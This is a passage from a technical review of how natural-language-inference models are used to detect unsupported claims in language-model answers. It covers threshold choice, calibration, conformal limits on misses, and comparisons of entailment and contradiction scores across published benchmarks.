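*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. At p = 0.3, for example, passing the answer has an expected loss of 1.2 and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.7, counting a false alarm as 1. If p_E is an accurate probability that the answer is supported, then p = 1 − p_E, and the system should flag answers with a p_E below 0.8.

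This assumes that an addition is as harmful as a contradiction, which an operator may not believe. Extending the calculation to three outcomes shows what each of the four rules implies. Let b be the benefit of flagging a contradicted claim, n the benefit of flagging an added one, and a the cost of flagging a supported one. Flagging is then worthwhile when

b × p_C + n × p_N > a × p_E

Since the probabilities sum to 1, all four rules can take this form. At the cutoffs used in the table above, a and b are equal, and the rules differ only in n:

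| Rule | Benefit of flagging an added claim, with a = b = 1 |
|---|---:|
| Entailment, t = 0.5 | 1 |
| Difference, d = 0 | 0 |
| Ratio, r = 0.5 | 0 |
| Contradiction, u = 0.5 | −1 |

The entailment rule suits an operator who, like Laban and colleagues, counts every addition as an error. The contradiction rule suits one who considers flagging an addition as much a false alarm as flagging a supported claim. An operator who finds additions harmless but doesn't mind seeing them flagged could use either of the other two rules. Adjusting the cutoffs allows intermediate positions. For instance, raising d to 0.3 gives n = 0.3, b = 1.3 and a = 0.7, so catching an addition has some value but much less than catching a contradiction.

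### Why softmax values need calibration

The cost rule only works if p is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers with p = 0.7 really are unsupported. The softmax formula doesn't ensure this, but training helps, because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match real frequencies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes BERT-type models as moderately well calibrated without further adjustment. But that applies to data like the training data, and a detector usually runs on different data.

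Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured how closely models' confidence matched their accuracy on data from outside the training dataset. They grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For BERT trained on SNLI, the gap was 2.5 percentage points on SNLI and 7.0 on MultiNLI. For RoBERTa, it was 1.9 and 3.6. Both test sets consist of sentence pairs written by people, so a language model's answer paired with a retrieved passage probably differs more from SNLI than MultiNLI does.

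These figures also cover only the probability of the model's top label. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues warn in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) that this is a much weaker test than checking the probabilities of all the classes. An entailment threshold requires p_E to be accurate even when neutral is the top label. Many detectors also use the highest p_E across dozens of chunks, and this maximum tends to rise with the number of chunks even if none supports the claim.

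Calibration corrects the scores using labelled examples the model was not trained on. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides z_E, z_N and z_C by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 3, 1 and −1 from the first section give a p_E of 0.665 instead of 0.867. The top label never changes, but p_E can fall below an entailment threshold of 0.8, as it does here. Decisions at a ratio cutoff of 0.5 stay the same, because dividing both scores by T doesn't change which is larger.

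Platt scaling fits an offset as well as a slope, so it can correct a model that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases, but it benefits from more data. Developers can apply either method to a detector's final score, which avoids the problem with maxima. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) feeds the outputs of two NLI models and measures of word overlap into a small classifier, then calibrates the classifier's score.

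In Desai and Durrett's experiments, temperature scaling reduced the gap on MultiNLI to 3.6 points for BERT and 1.5 for RoBERTa. It is unclear whether this required labelled examples from MultiNLI. They say they chose T on the original dataset, but they also list a separate T for MultiNLI.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares calibrating to the majority label with calibrating to the spread of opinion, using NLI pairs that 100 people each labelled. Fitting T to the majority label left the models too confident relative to that spread, and matching the spread took a T about 2.2 to 3.5 times as large. Isotonic regression had the same problem. The dataset consists of ambiguous pairs, and the models were only 50% to 53% accurate on half of it, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary answers. Still, a p_E of 0.9 calibrated to majority labels estimates the chance that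 most readers would accept the claim, rather than the share of readers who would.

A system with one fixed cost ratio doesn't need full calibration. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, its probabilities need to be accurate only at its threshold, and its other scores only need to fall on the correct side. Full calibration lets an operator move the threshold when costs change without refitting it.

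### Four ways to choose a threshold

The simplest choice is to flag an answer when p_E is below 0.5. Under the cost rule, this is right if the scores are calibrated and both mistakes are equally bad. This threshold needs no labelled data, but the operator can't tell how many errors it will let through.

A second method uses labelled validation data to find the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is recall (the true-positive rate) minus the false-positive rate, the share of supported answers that the detector flags. This threshold also gives the best balanced accuracy. If p is calibrated, the detector then flags every answer whose p exceeds the overall share of unsupported answers. In the first section's example of 200 answers, 15% are unsupported, so the threshold is 0.15. Under the cost rule, that threshold is right only if a miss is 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so an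 operator who uses this method accepts that ratio without choosing it. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, notes that the method does not target any particular false-alarm rate.

Because it uses rates within each group, the best raw cutoff stays the same if unsupported answers become more common, provided that the scores within each group keep the same distribution. The third method, maximising F1, lacks this property. F1 combines precision and recall:

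F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of unsupported answers caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The detector in the first section has an F1 of 36/65, or 0.55.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated probabilities, the threshold on p that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it can never be above 0.5, even if false alarms are very harmful. The threshold also depends on the other answers in the batch. In one of their examples, an item with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it is the most suspect in its batch. If all the others are at 0.5, the threshold is near 1/3 and the item is not flagged. A detector with no information does best by flagging everything. With 15% unsupported answers, this gives an F1 of 0.26 and a threshold of 0.13, just below the 0.15 that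 such a detector would assign to every answer.

Goswami and Kurra choose thresholds that maximise F1 while keeping precision at or above 0.70. Their thresholds are 0.377 for summaries, 0.395 for question answering and 0.421 for dialogue. Lipton and colleagues' result predicts thresholds of half the F1 score, which would be 0.388, 0.489 and 0.370. The dialogue threshold is higher than predicted, probably because of the precision requirement, since precision there was only 0.706. For question answering, the classifier separated hallucinated answers from the others so well that the exact threshold hardly mattered. About half of the test answers were hallucinated, so these thresholds would not necessarily give the best F1 where hallucinations are rare.

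### Setting a limit on misses

The fourth method, conformal prediction, starts from the miss rate an operator will accept. Suppose the limit is 10% and the operator has 99 unsupported answers. The system sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest suspicion score among them and flags every new answer that scores at least that high. If a new unsupported answer is exchangeable with the 99, meaning it could equally well have been one of them, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which has a 10% probability.

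For n examples and a limit of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × α, rounded down. If the position rounds down to 0, the system must flag everything. *The Semantic Illusion* rounds up instead, so the true miss rate can exceed the limit by up to 1/(n + 1), which is less than 0.2 percentage points with its roughly 600 examples.

The guarantee does not require calibrated scores, and it holds even if the supported answers change. But it applies to the average over all unsupported answers, so the miss rate can be higher for some topics or kinds of error. It also puts no limit on false alarms, so a useless detector that flags every answer would satisfy it. In *The Semantic Illusion*, an NLI-based detector with a target of catching 95% of hallucinations caught 94.2% on HaluEval but also flagged every supported answer.

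*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of error. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use it to limit the share of medical summaries that contain at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. For n labelled summaries, they choose the lowest cutoff on the support score that satisfies

(n × observed share + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The share is calculated over all summaries, including those with no errors. If only 10% of summaries contained an unsupported sentence, a detector that never flagged anything could meet a limit of 15%. The guarantee also requires future summaries as a whole to resemble the labelled ones, including in how often they contain errors.

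Bedi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a threshold with a limit of 15%. A fixed threshold of 0.5 exceeded the limit in five of seven combinations of detector and dataset. Thresholds chosen for the best F1 exceeded their limits in 22 of 30 tests, some of which concerned omissions from summaries instead of hallucinations. Conformal thresholds stayed close to the limit, but the amount of review they required varied widely by detector. They flagged between 40% and 74% of summary sentences with a DeBERTa NLI model, compared with 8% to 24% with GPT-5-mini as an LLM judge. GPT-5 had supplied the labels, which may have favoured a judge from the same family.

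### Passing, flagging or asking a reviewer

A system can also use two thresholds and send the cases in between to a reviewer. If a review costs C_review and is always correct, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to pass an answer when p < C_review / C_miss, flag it when p > 1 − C_review / C_false, and refer it otherwise. With a false alarm costing 1, a miss 4 and a review 0.25, the cutoffs are 0.0625 and 0.75. If 1 − p_E were calibrated in the company example, the system would pass the founding date at 0.05, refer the claim about two engineers at 0.70, and flag the other two claims. With these error costs, referral stops being worthwhile once a review costs 0.8. When misses and false alarms both cost 1 and a review costs c, the policy becomes Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives as referring every case with a probability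 between c and 1 − c.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish between rejecting ambiguous cases and rejecting novel ones, which differ from the training data. Rejecting cases whose probabilities fall in a middle band is designed for ambiguity. It does not catch confident mistakes such as the house "built for inspection" in Falke and colleagues' test.

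Goswami and Kurra tested a version that declined to judge about 10% of answers. Precision rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on summaries and from 0.71 to 0.78 on dialogue. Their F1 scores imply that this version also caught fewer hallucinations, with recall falling from 0.85 to about 0.77 on summaries and from 0.78 to about 0.67 on dialogue.

The reviewer can be a stronger model, which costs money only on the referred cases. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 shared 15 of the 75 errors that a cheaper judge, JEV, made on one benchmark, so referral could have corrected at most 60 of them.

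Other systems try a cheap repair when a score falls in the middle band. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a system for reports on computer failures that uses LLM judges instead of NLI. The system sends out a report unchanged if it scores at least 0.80, rewrites the text if it scores between 0.65 and 0.80, and repeats part of the investigation if it scores below 0.65. Repeating part of the investigation typically costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite.

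Oddly, a contradicted claim lowers the score behind these thresholds less than an unsupported one does. The score divides the weight of the supported claims by the total weight, in which contradicted claims count only half. With equal weights otherwise, three supported claims and one unsupported claim score 0.75, which leads to a rewrite. If the fourth claim contradicts the evidence instead, the score is 3/3.5, or 0.86, and the report goes out unchanged.

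An NLI detector can avoid this by using separate thresholds for p_E and p_C. It could flag a claim as contradicted if p_C is above 0.5, pass it if p_E is above 0.5, and send everything else to a reviewer, marked "not found in the context". In the company example, the detector flags the wrong date for going public and sends both additions to the reviewer, who can check whether they are true. This suits operators who accept true additions but not false ones. But it could create a lot of work for reviewers in dialogue, where Steen and colleagues found that many faithful replies have a p_E near 0.

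## Experiments comparing entailment scores with contradiction scores

Detectors published in 2026 still differ on which probability they use. Cherif's score uses only p_E. The NLI detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses only p_C, although its premises are other answers to the same question rather than a context. Several teams have tried both probabilities on the same texts, and the better one varied with the model's training data, the premise and the kind of error.

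### The difference score on nine datasets

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) used NLI models to grade machine translations and summaries, and found that subtracting the contradiction probability (p_C) from the entailment probability (p_E) helped in some of these tasks. Steen and colleagues (2023) tested this difference as a measure of faithfulness, using DeBERTa-large (about 350 million parameters) trained on MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI and two other NLI datasets. Their test data came from TRUE, a benchmark that puts labelled summaries, dialogue replies and paraphrases into one format. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100.

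| Dataset | Type | Texts | AUC with p_E alone | Change with p_E − p_C | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DialFact | dialogue | 8,689 | 81.8 | +9.1 | +8.3 to +9.9 |
| Q2 | dialogue | 1,088 | 79.8 | +6.5 | +5.1 to +7.9 |
| QAGS-C | summaries | 235 | 74.1 | +1.2 | +0.5 to +2.0 |
| SummEval | summaries | 1,600 | 72.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 to +1.3 |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 8,000 | 87.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 to +0.5 |
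| FRANK | summaries | 671 | 85.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 to +0.5 |
| QAGS-X | summaries | 239 | 81.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 to +0.9 |
| MNBM | summaries | 2,500 | 74.6 | −0.8 | −2.1 to +0.5 |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 836 | 80.4 | −1.1 | −3.0 to +0.6 |

The average gain was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.2. Nearly all of it came from DialFact and Q2, and the gain on the other seven datasets averaged 0.2 points. The losses on BEGIN and MNBM were small enough to be due to chance.

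Steen and colleagues explained the gain with a histogram of the scores, which showed that the model classed faithful texts with a p_E near 0 as neutral, and that the texts it classed as contradictions were nearly always unfaithful. Those faithful texts made up more than a quarter of the 9,803 in the nine datasets. Suppose two replies both have a p_E of 0.02. If the first has a p_N of 0.95 and a p_C of 0.03, its difference score is −0.01. If the second has a p_N of 0.03 and a p_C of 0.95, its difference score is −0.93. An entailment threshold treats the two alike, but the difference score ranks the second as far more suspect.

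The difference score cannot separate a harmless remark from an invented detail if the model classes both as neutral. This probably explains why it did not help on MNBM, the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled, where the main fault was added information. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) notes that the neutral class covers unrelated texts, inferences that fail for pragmatic reasons, and hypotheses that are more specific than the premise. An invented detail usually belongs to the last group, but p_N alone does not show which group a pair belongs to.

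A high p_C also looks like a more reliable warning sign in these datasets because 59% of their texts are unfaithful. Where unsupported answers are rarer, a smaller share of the texts the model labels as contradictions will be unfaithful. DialFact and PAWS supply 70% of the texts, so the pattern in the histogram may be weaker for summaries.

### Remarks that need no support

Many of the faithful replies with a low p_E contained personal remarks, like the one about loving pancakes in the previous section. Steen and colleagues used the word "I" as a rough marker of such remarks. On Q2, the model's scores were negatively correlated with the presence of "I" (−0.32), while the human labels were almost uncorrelated with it (−0.03). The model therefore gave lower scores to replies with remarks that annotators had ignored.

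To fix this, the team trained the model to ignore such phrases too. They wrote ten phrases of the kind that caused errors, such as "I am not sure, but", "Here is what I know:" and "I love that!". They put a random phrase in front of the hypothesis in each of ANLI's 162,865 training examples, kept the original label, and trained the model further on both the altered and unaltered examples. Without the difference score, this training raised AUC by 4.2 points on Q2, 3.3 on DialFact and 1.6 on average. The choice of phrases mattered little. In ten repeats with only five of the ten phrases, even the worst run on Q2 and DialFact beat the model without this training.

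A third change, Monte Carlo dropout, averages 15 runs of the model, each with a random part of the network switched off. It added 0.8 points on average. All three changes together raised average AUC from 79.8 to 83.2, compared with 81.5 for an NLI model with 11 billion parameters. The first two changes alone raised it to 82.7, using a fifteenth of the computation.

The new training did not improve results on BEGIN because faithful replies in that dataset contain "I" less often. The replies come from the language models GPT-2 and T5. A later version of the dataset records which model wrote each reply, and in it GPT-2 used "I" more often and was less faithful. Penalising personal remarks therefore happens to work on BEGIN. The same bias may explain why the difference score did slightly worse there, since that score is also more lenient towards neutral replies.

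Polite or cautious wording still affects NLI scores in newer systems. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, found that openings such as "Based on the provided context" lower p_E even when the answer is correct. Their system's overall trust score, which includes p_E, averaged about 0.83 for Llama 3.3 and 0.64 for Qwen 3.5 when the retrieved documents were clean. They attribute the gap to Qwen's wordier, more hedged answers. A system that extracts claims could remove such phrases before NLI scoring, without retraining.

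### Entailment and contradiction in summaries

In 2021, Laban and colleagues compared the entailment, contradiction and neutral probabilities by training SummaC-Conv, their model that learns to combine sentence scores, on different subsets of the three. They repeated this with three NLI models trained on different data. The figures are average balanced accuracies, in per cent, on the six SummaC datasets.

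| Probabilities used | VitaminC and MultiNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| p_E | 74.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| p_C | 72.5 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| p_N | 71.2 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| p_E and p_C | 74.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| All three | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.0 |

With the best model, entailment alone beat contradiction alone by 1.9 points, and adding contradiction to entailment made the result slightly worse. With the other two models, entailment and contradiction were level, and using both improved the result by 0.4 or 1.0 points. Laban and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this comparison, so gaps this small are weak evidence. Steen and colleagues found a large gain from using both scores in dialogue, but no gain that large appears in this table. This agrees with Steen and colleagues' results on summaries, where the largest gain was 1.2 points.

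The experiment also does not test a contradiction threshold. SummaC-Conv uses the full distribution of p_C values, so it can learn that a few high values are normal, which a rule based only on the highest p_C cannot do. The artificial errors in its training data also tend to contradict the source, which may have made p_C look more useful than it would be for detecting additions.

### Finding an altered sentence in Wikipedia

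Contradiction scores did much better than entailment scores in a task that required finding a conflict. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) altered one sentence in the introduction of an English Wikipedia article. They then compared every sentence of that introduction with introductions on the same subject from ten other language editions, translated into English. For example, they changed a sentence about Mars to call Olympus Mons the second-highest mountain in the solar system instead of the highest on any planet. They made 824 such alterations across 144 subjects.

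The NLI model was a T5-large trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, FEVER and VitaminC. Ranking the sentences by p_C put the altered sentence first in 68.2% of cases and in the top five in 89.1%, compared with 17.1% and 46.5% for a random order. Ranking by lowest p_E put it in the top five in only 17.4% of cases, far worse than chance.

Schuster and colleagues traced this failure to facts that the alteration had left intact. The altered Mars sentence still called Olympus Mons the largest volcano, and the other articles supported that. An unaltered sentence can also have a low p_E because no other introduction mentions its subject. Splitting each sentence into claims would probably have helped the entailment ranking, since the false claim about the mountain's height would have been scored separately.

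The method also found real disagreements. Of 53 sentences about the novel *Dracula*, the model's top-ranked one was a French sentence that disagreed with other editions about Bram Stoker's nationality. An editor had added the claim in January 2017, and it had stayed for more than five years. For the article on Big Ben, the top result was a Chinese sentence that the translation software had probably garbled.

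The training data made a large difference. A model trained only on MultiNLI put the altered sentence first in 35.3% of cases, and one trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI did so in 38.6%. Adding FEVER and VitaminC raised the figure to 68.2%. But the alterations came from VitaminC's test set, so the best model had been trained on edits of the same kind. Its advantage might be smaller with errors that a language model makes.

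### High contradiction scores for unrelated text

All these comparisons used premises about the same subject as the text being checked, but retrieval systems often supply passages about other subjects. Giri and colleagues check an answer against several retrieved documents with bart-large-mnli, a widely available model trained on MultiNLI. They noticed that the model gave a p_C of about 0.99 to unrelated text as well as to real contradictions. They therefore score answers on entailment alone, and return a neutral 0.5 if no document gives a meaningful entailment signal. They do not report how often the problem occurred.

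Li and colleagues used the same model for their "NLI contradiction" baseline, with the question as the premise. They also amplified p_C values above 0.5 and compressed those below, which would make any false contradictions more prominent.

*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traces false contradictions to an assumption, shared by SNLI and most other NLI datasets, that both texts describe the same situation. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, which makes sense only if both sentences describe the same scene. A model trained on many such examples learns to treat differences between texts as contradictions, even when the texts are about different things.

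The team first checked FEVER claims against sentences from the wrong Wikipedia pages. A RoBERTa model trained on several NLI sets predicted contradiction much more often than entailment, although sentences from the wrong page should rarely contradict or entail a claim. The researchers then examined 1,143 pairs, drawn from FEVER and VitaminC claims, in which the model had predicted entailment or contradiction from the wrong page. They judged 905 of these pairs to be neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictory and 37 entailed. The model had predicted contradiction for one neutral pair in which the claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal and the sentence described possible deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place.

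These pairs form a benchmark called RefNLI. The figure of 905 out of 1,143 shows that when this model classed an off-topic premise as supporting or contradicting the hypothesis, it was usually wrong. It is not the error rate on all off-topic premises, because the selection left out every pair that the model had classed as neutral.

### Scientific claims without evidence

In November 2026, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested the ratio score on 2,035 scientific claims. Their NLI model was a DeBERTa-v3 trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI. Under the cutoffs described in the previous section, only ratios between 0.48 and 0.52 counted as "Not Enough Evidence".

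Of the 1,025 claims that belonged in the last category, the system recognised 47, or 5%. It labelled 447 of the others as supported and 531 as contradicted. If the ratios had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 4% would have fallen in the band, so the result is close to what random ratios would give. The system found 89% of the contradicted claims, but only 15% of its "Contradict" verdicts were correct.

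The rule caused many of these errors. For 61.5% of the 978 wrongly labelled claims, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the ratio left out the neutral probability. A rule that returned "Not Enough Evidence" whenever the neutral share was above 90% would have labelled about 600 of these claims correctly. The team could not have discovered this from its tuning data, which had no such claims.

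Counting the neutral probability would not have corrected every error. One claim was 96% neutral with a ratio of 0.517, just below the cutoff of 0.52, so the system answered "Not Enough Evidence" when the correct label was "Support". A neutral rule would not have corrected this verdict, because the model had scored the supporting evidence as neutral. Another claim was 97% neutral with a ratio of 0.551, so the system answered "Support" when the evidence was insufficient. A neutral rule would have corrected that error. In both cases, the entailment and contradiction probabilities being compared were very small.

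Accuracy also differed between the test's two datasets. The NLI model scored 0.743 on SciFact, where every remaining claim was either supported or contradicted, and 0.270 on CliniFact, where none was contradicted. Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on SciFact, so the NLI model was competitive when the evidence either supported or contradicted the claim. But its score was only a modest improvement on the 0.66 that always answering "Support" would have achieved.

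The precision of "Contradict" changed even more. The reported figures imply that at least 58% of these verdicts were correct on SciFact. On CliniFact, all 697 were wrong, and 166 of those claims were supported. The rule's narrow band cannot explain why the model scored contradiction above entailment in those 166 cases. The two datasets also differ in subject and style, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of missing evidence on the gap from that of CliniFact's clinical language.

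### Choosing the best support and the best conflict separately

A detector called HallDetect applies the difference score to long sources. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, first have a language model copy out up to ten claims from the answer. They then divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, from the whole document down to a sentence or a short passage. A DeBERTa-v3-large model compares every claim with every chunk. The score of a claim c is

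s(c) = highest p_E over all chunks − highest p_C over all chunks

The two maxima can come from different chunks. If every claim has a positive score, the answer's hallucination score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores:

1 − (s(c_1) × s(c_2) × … × s(c_n))^(1/n)

If any claim scores 0 or less, the hallucination score is 1. The system flags an answer at 0.5 or above.

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with an invented news story about a transit plan. One claim in the answer is that the mayor opposed the plan. Its highest p_E is 0.18 and its highest p_C is 0.86, because one sentence in the story describes her praising the plan, so the claim scores −0.68. Another claim is that the new stations will have underground parking, which the story never mentions. Its highest p_E is 0.06 and its highest p_C is 0.21, so it scores −0.15. Either claim alone would be enough to flag the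 answer.

The next table compares HallDetect with a baseline that gives the same NLI model the whole source and the whole answer and uses only p_E. The ranges for HallDetect cover three language models used to extract the claims.

| Benchmark | HallDetect precision | HallDetect recall | Baseline precision | Baseline recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QAGS-CNN/DM, news summaries | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
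| FalseSum, altered summaries | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| PubMedQA, medical questions | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| TofuEval, dialogue summaries | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

HallDetect found many more of the unsupported answers than the baseline did, but it also raised many more false alarms on news summaries. In the version of that dataset that Steen and colleagues used, 52% of the summaries were unfaithful. Assuming the same proportion, HallDetect would have flagged between 58% and 78% of the faithful summaries, compared with 11% for the baseline. The comparison does not show what p_C contributed, because HallDetect also splits the answer into claims and the source into chunks. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test these changes separately.

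Choosing the two maxima separately probably causes false alarms. In a single pair, a p_E of 0.97 leaves at most 0.03 for p_C. In HallDetect, a claim can have a p_E of 0.97 from the chunk that supports it and a p_C of 0.98 from an unrelated chunk. Its score is then −0.01, which flags the whole answer. If 2% of unrelated chunks produced such a false contradiction, a claim compared with 30 of them would have a 45% chance of at least one, assuming independent errors. HallDetect's chunks overlap, so the real figure would differ, but the risk would still increase with the number of chunks. Oukelmoun and colleagues also report that pronouns separated from the names they refer to cause false contradictions.

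The geometric mean creates the opposite problem for additions. Suppose an invented detail has a highest p_E of 0.05 and a highest p_C of 0.04, so that it scores 0.01, and every other claim in the answer scores 0.95. In an answer with five claims, the hallucination score is

1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.01)^(1/5) = 0.62

and the system flags the answer. With ten claims, it is

1 − (0.95⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.40

and the system misses the same invented detail. The change comes between seven claims and eight. If p_C had been 0.06 instead of 0.04, the claim would have scored −0.01 and the system would have flagged the answer at any length. A separate entailment threshold for each claim would catch the detail in either case, because a p_E of 0.05 is low however many other claims the answer contains.

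### When a high contradiction probability is reliable

Training on difficult or contrasting examples makes p_C more reliable, but it does not solve the problem of unrelated premises. Chen and colleagues trained T5-large on different NLI sets and tested each version on RefNLI. The model's contradiction predictions were correct 8% of the time after training on SNLI, 11% after MultiNLI, 19% after ANLI and 20% after VitaminC. Training on these four sets plus FEVER gave 16%. Only 6% of the pairs were real contradictions, so all of these results are better than chance, but none is good enough for a detector that flags every predicted contradiction.

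The same models ranked the pairs much better than these figures suggest. The AUC for contradiction was 0.72 after training on SNLI, 0.88 after MultiNLI and 0.92 after ANLI. A higher cutoff for p_C could therefore remove many false contradictions, if the operator chooses it using data that includes off-topic passages. Filtering passages by similarity first is not enough, because RefNLI's premises came from the top ten results of a keyword search, and the sentences that caused errors in the system of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues were the five most relevant in each claim's own source. A high p_C is more trustworthy when the premise clearly concerns the same person, event or quantity as the claim, as it usually did in the Wikipedia experiment.

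A low p_C is weak evidence that an answer is supported, because most answers that add unsupported information have one too. Schuster and colleagues tested this with DocNLI, a dataset of long texts labeled either "entail" or "not entail". Accepting every text with a p_C of at most 0.5 captured 97% of the entailed texts, but only 18% of the accepted texts were entailed. After they tuned each cutoff on 500 examples, the F1 score for finding entailed texts was 0.41 with p_E, 0.40 with the ratio score and 0.36 with p_C. DocNLI's "not entail" texts come from automatic edits, some of which may have left the facts intact, and this probably lowered all three scores. Even p_E worked best with a strict cutoff of 0.95.

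## How well the detectors do on labelled benchmarks, and whether thresholds transfer

Many tests of detectors that need little compute use HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark that covers question answering, dialogue and summaries. About half of its answers are unsupported, and ChatGPT wrote these when prompted for plausible but incorrect text. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran a small NLI model on HaluEval using only a laptop. The model was a DeBERTa with 184 million parameters, trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI. The premise was the first 800 characters of the source plus up to 200 characters of the question or conversation, and the hypothesis was the unaltered answer. The detector flagged an answer when 1 − p_E passed a threshold. For each task, they chose the threshold with the highest Youden index on 1,000 answers and tested it on 2,000 others.

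On question answering, the detector had a precision of 0.865, a recall of 0.625 and an AUC of 0.795. Dialogue was harder, with an AUC of 0.713. (On summaries the same set-up did little better than guessing, largely because it cut off most of each document.)

On question answering, the misses were fluent fabrications such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama", and the false alarms were short, correct answers such as "Queen Margrethe II" and "two". The premise contained the question, but a text cannot entail "two", because it is not a statement. Converting the question and answer into a statement would probably have removed some of these false alarms, so the model may be able to do better than 0.795.

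Faujdar and Kadvani also combined the NLI score with embedding similarity, which compares vectors representing two texts to measure how close they are in topic and wording. This raised the AUC to 0.873 on question answering and 0.749 on dialogue. Unexpectedly, the gain comes from counting similarity to the source against an answer, which works because HaluEval's wrong answers overlap with their sources more than its right ones do. Used the same way, a plain measure of shared word sequences reached 0.817 on question answering without any NLI model. Length is a likely reason, since many right answers are only a name or number, while the wrong ones, written by ChatGPT, are often full sentences. The combined detector would penalise a system for faithfully copying a sentence from its source, so its lead may not hold outside HaluEval.

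### When unsupported answers are rare

Half of HaluEval's answers are unsupported, a far higher share than most operators would tolerate in a running system. Recall and the false-alarm rate need not change when errors become rarer, but precision does. On balanced data, the false-alarm rate F follows from the precision P and the recall R:

F = R × (1 − P) / P = 0.625 × 0.135 / 0.865 = 0.098

If a share π of all answers is unsupported, precision becomes

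π × R / (π × R + (1 − π) × F)

If 5% of 1,000 answers are unsupported, the detector flags 31 of the 50 unsupported answers and 93 of the 950 supported ones, so only a quarter of its flags are correct. The table applies the same calculation to both tasks.

| Task and detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% unsupported | At 20% | At 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, NLI | 0.625 | 0.098 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
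| Questions, NLI and similarity | 0.766 | 0.167 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Dialogue, NLI | 0.781 | 0.521 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Dialogue, NLI and similarity | 0.756 | 0.425 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On question answering, the combined detector ranks answers better than NLI alone but has lower precision, because its threshold flags more answers, both right and wrong. A stricter threshold would raise precision. If 5% of answers are wrong, a detector with a recall of 0.625 needs a false-alarm rate of 3.3% or less for at least half of its flags to be correct. At that error rate, keeping the Youden threshold makes sense only if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

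### Why thresholds move between datasets

Laban and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each of their six summarisation datasets, in which the share of supported summaries ranged from 6% to 91%. A change in that share alone does not change which threshold gives the best balanced accuracy, but differences in the scores can. A longer source has more chunks and so a higher maximum p_E, while wordy or hedged answers score lower than plain ones. Annotators differ in how they treat additions, so an answer with the same p_E can be labelled "supported" in one dataset and "unsupported" in another. An operator with a new application often has no labelled answers to tune on.

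*MiniCheck* therefore tested detectors in 2024 without tuning their thresholds to each dataset. Its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, originally combined ten datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims come from language models, and nobody inserted errors into them. Each detector used one threshold for all ten datasets, set at the midpoint of its score range, usually 0.5. A second run tuned the threshold on each dataset's validation data. The figures are average balanced accuracies in per cent.

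| Checker | One fixed threshold | Tuned per dataset | Gain from tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T5 with 11 billion parameters, NLI data | 61.0 | 62.9 | 1.9 |
| Flan-T5, a subset of ANLI | 59.9 | 69.1 | 9.2 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 67.9 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
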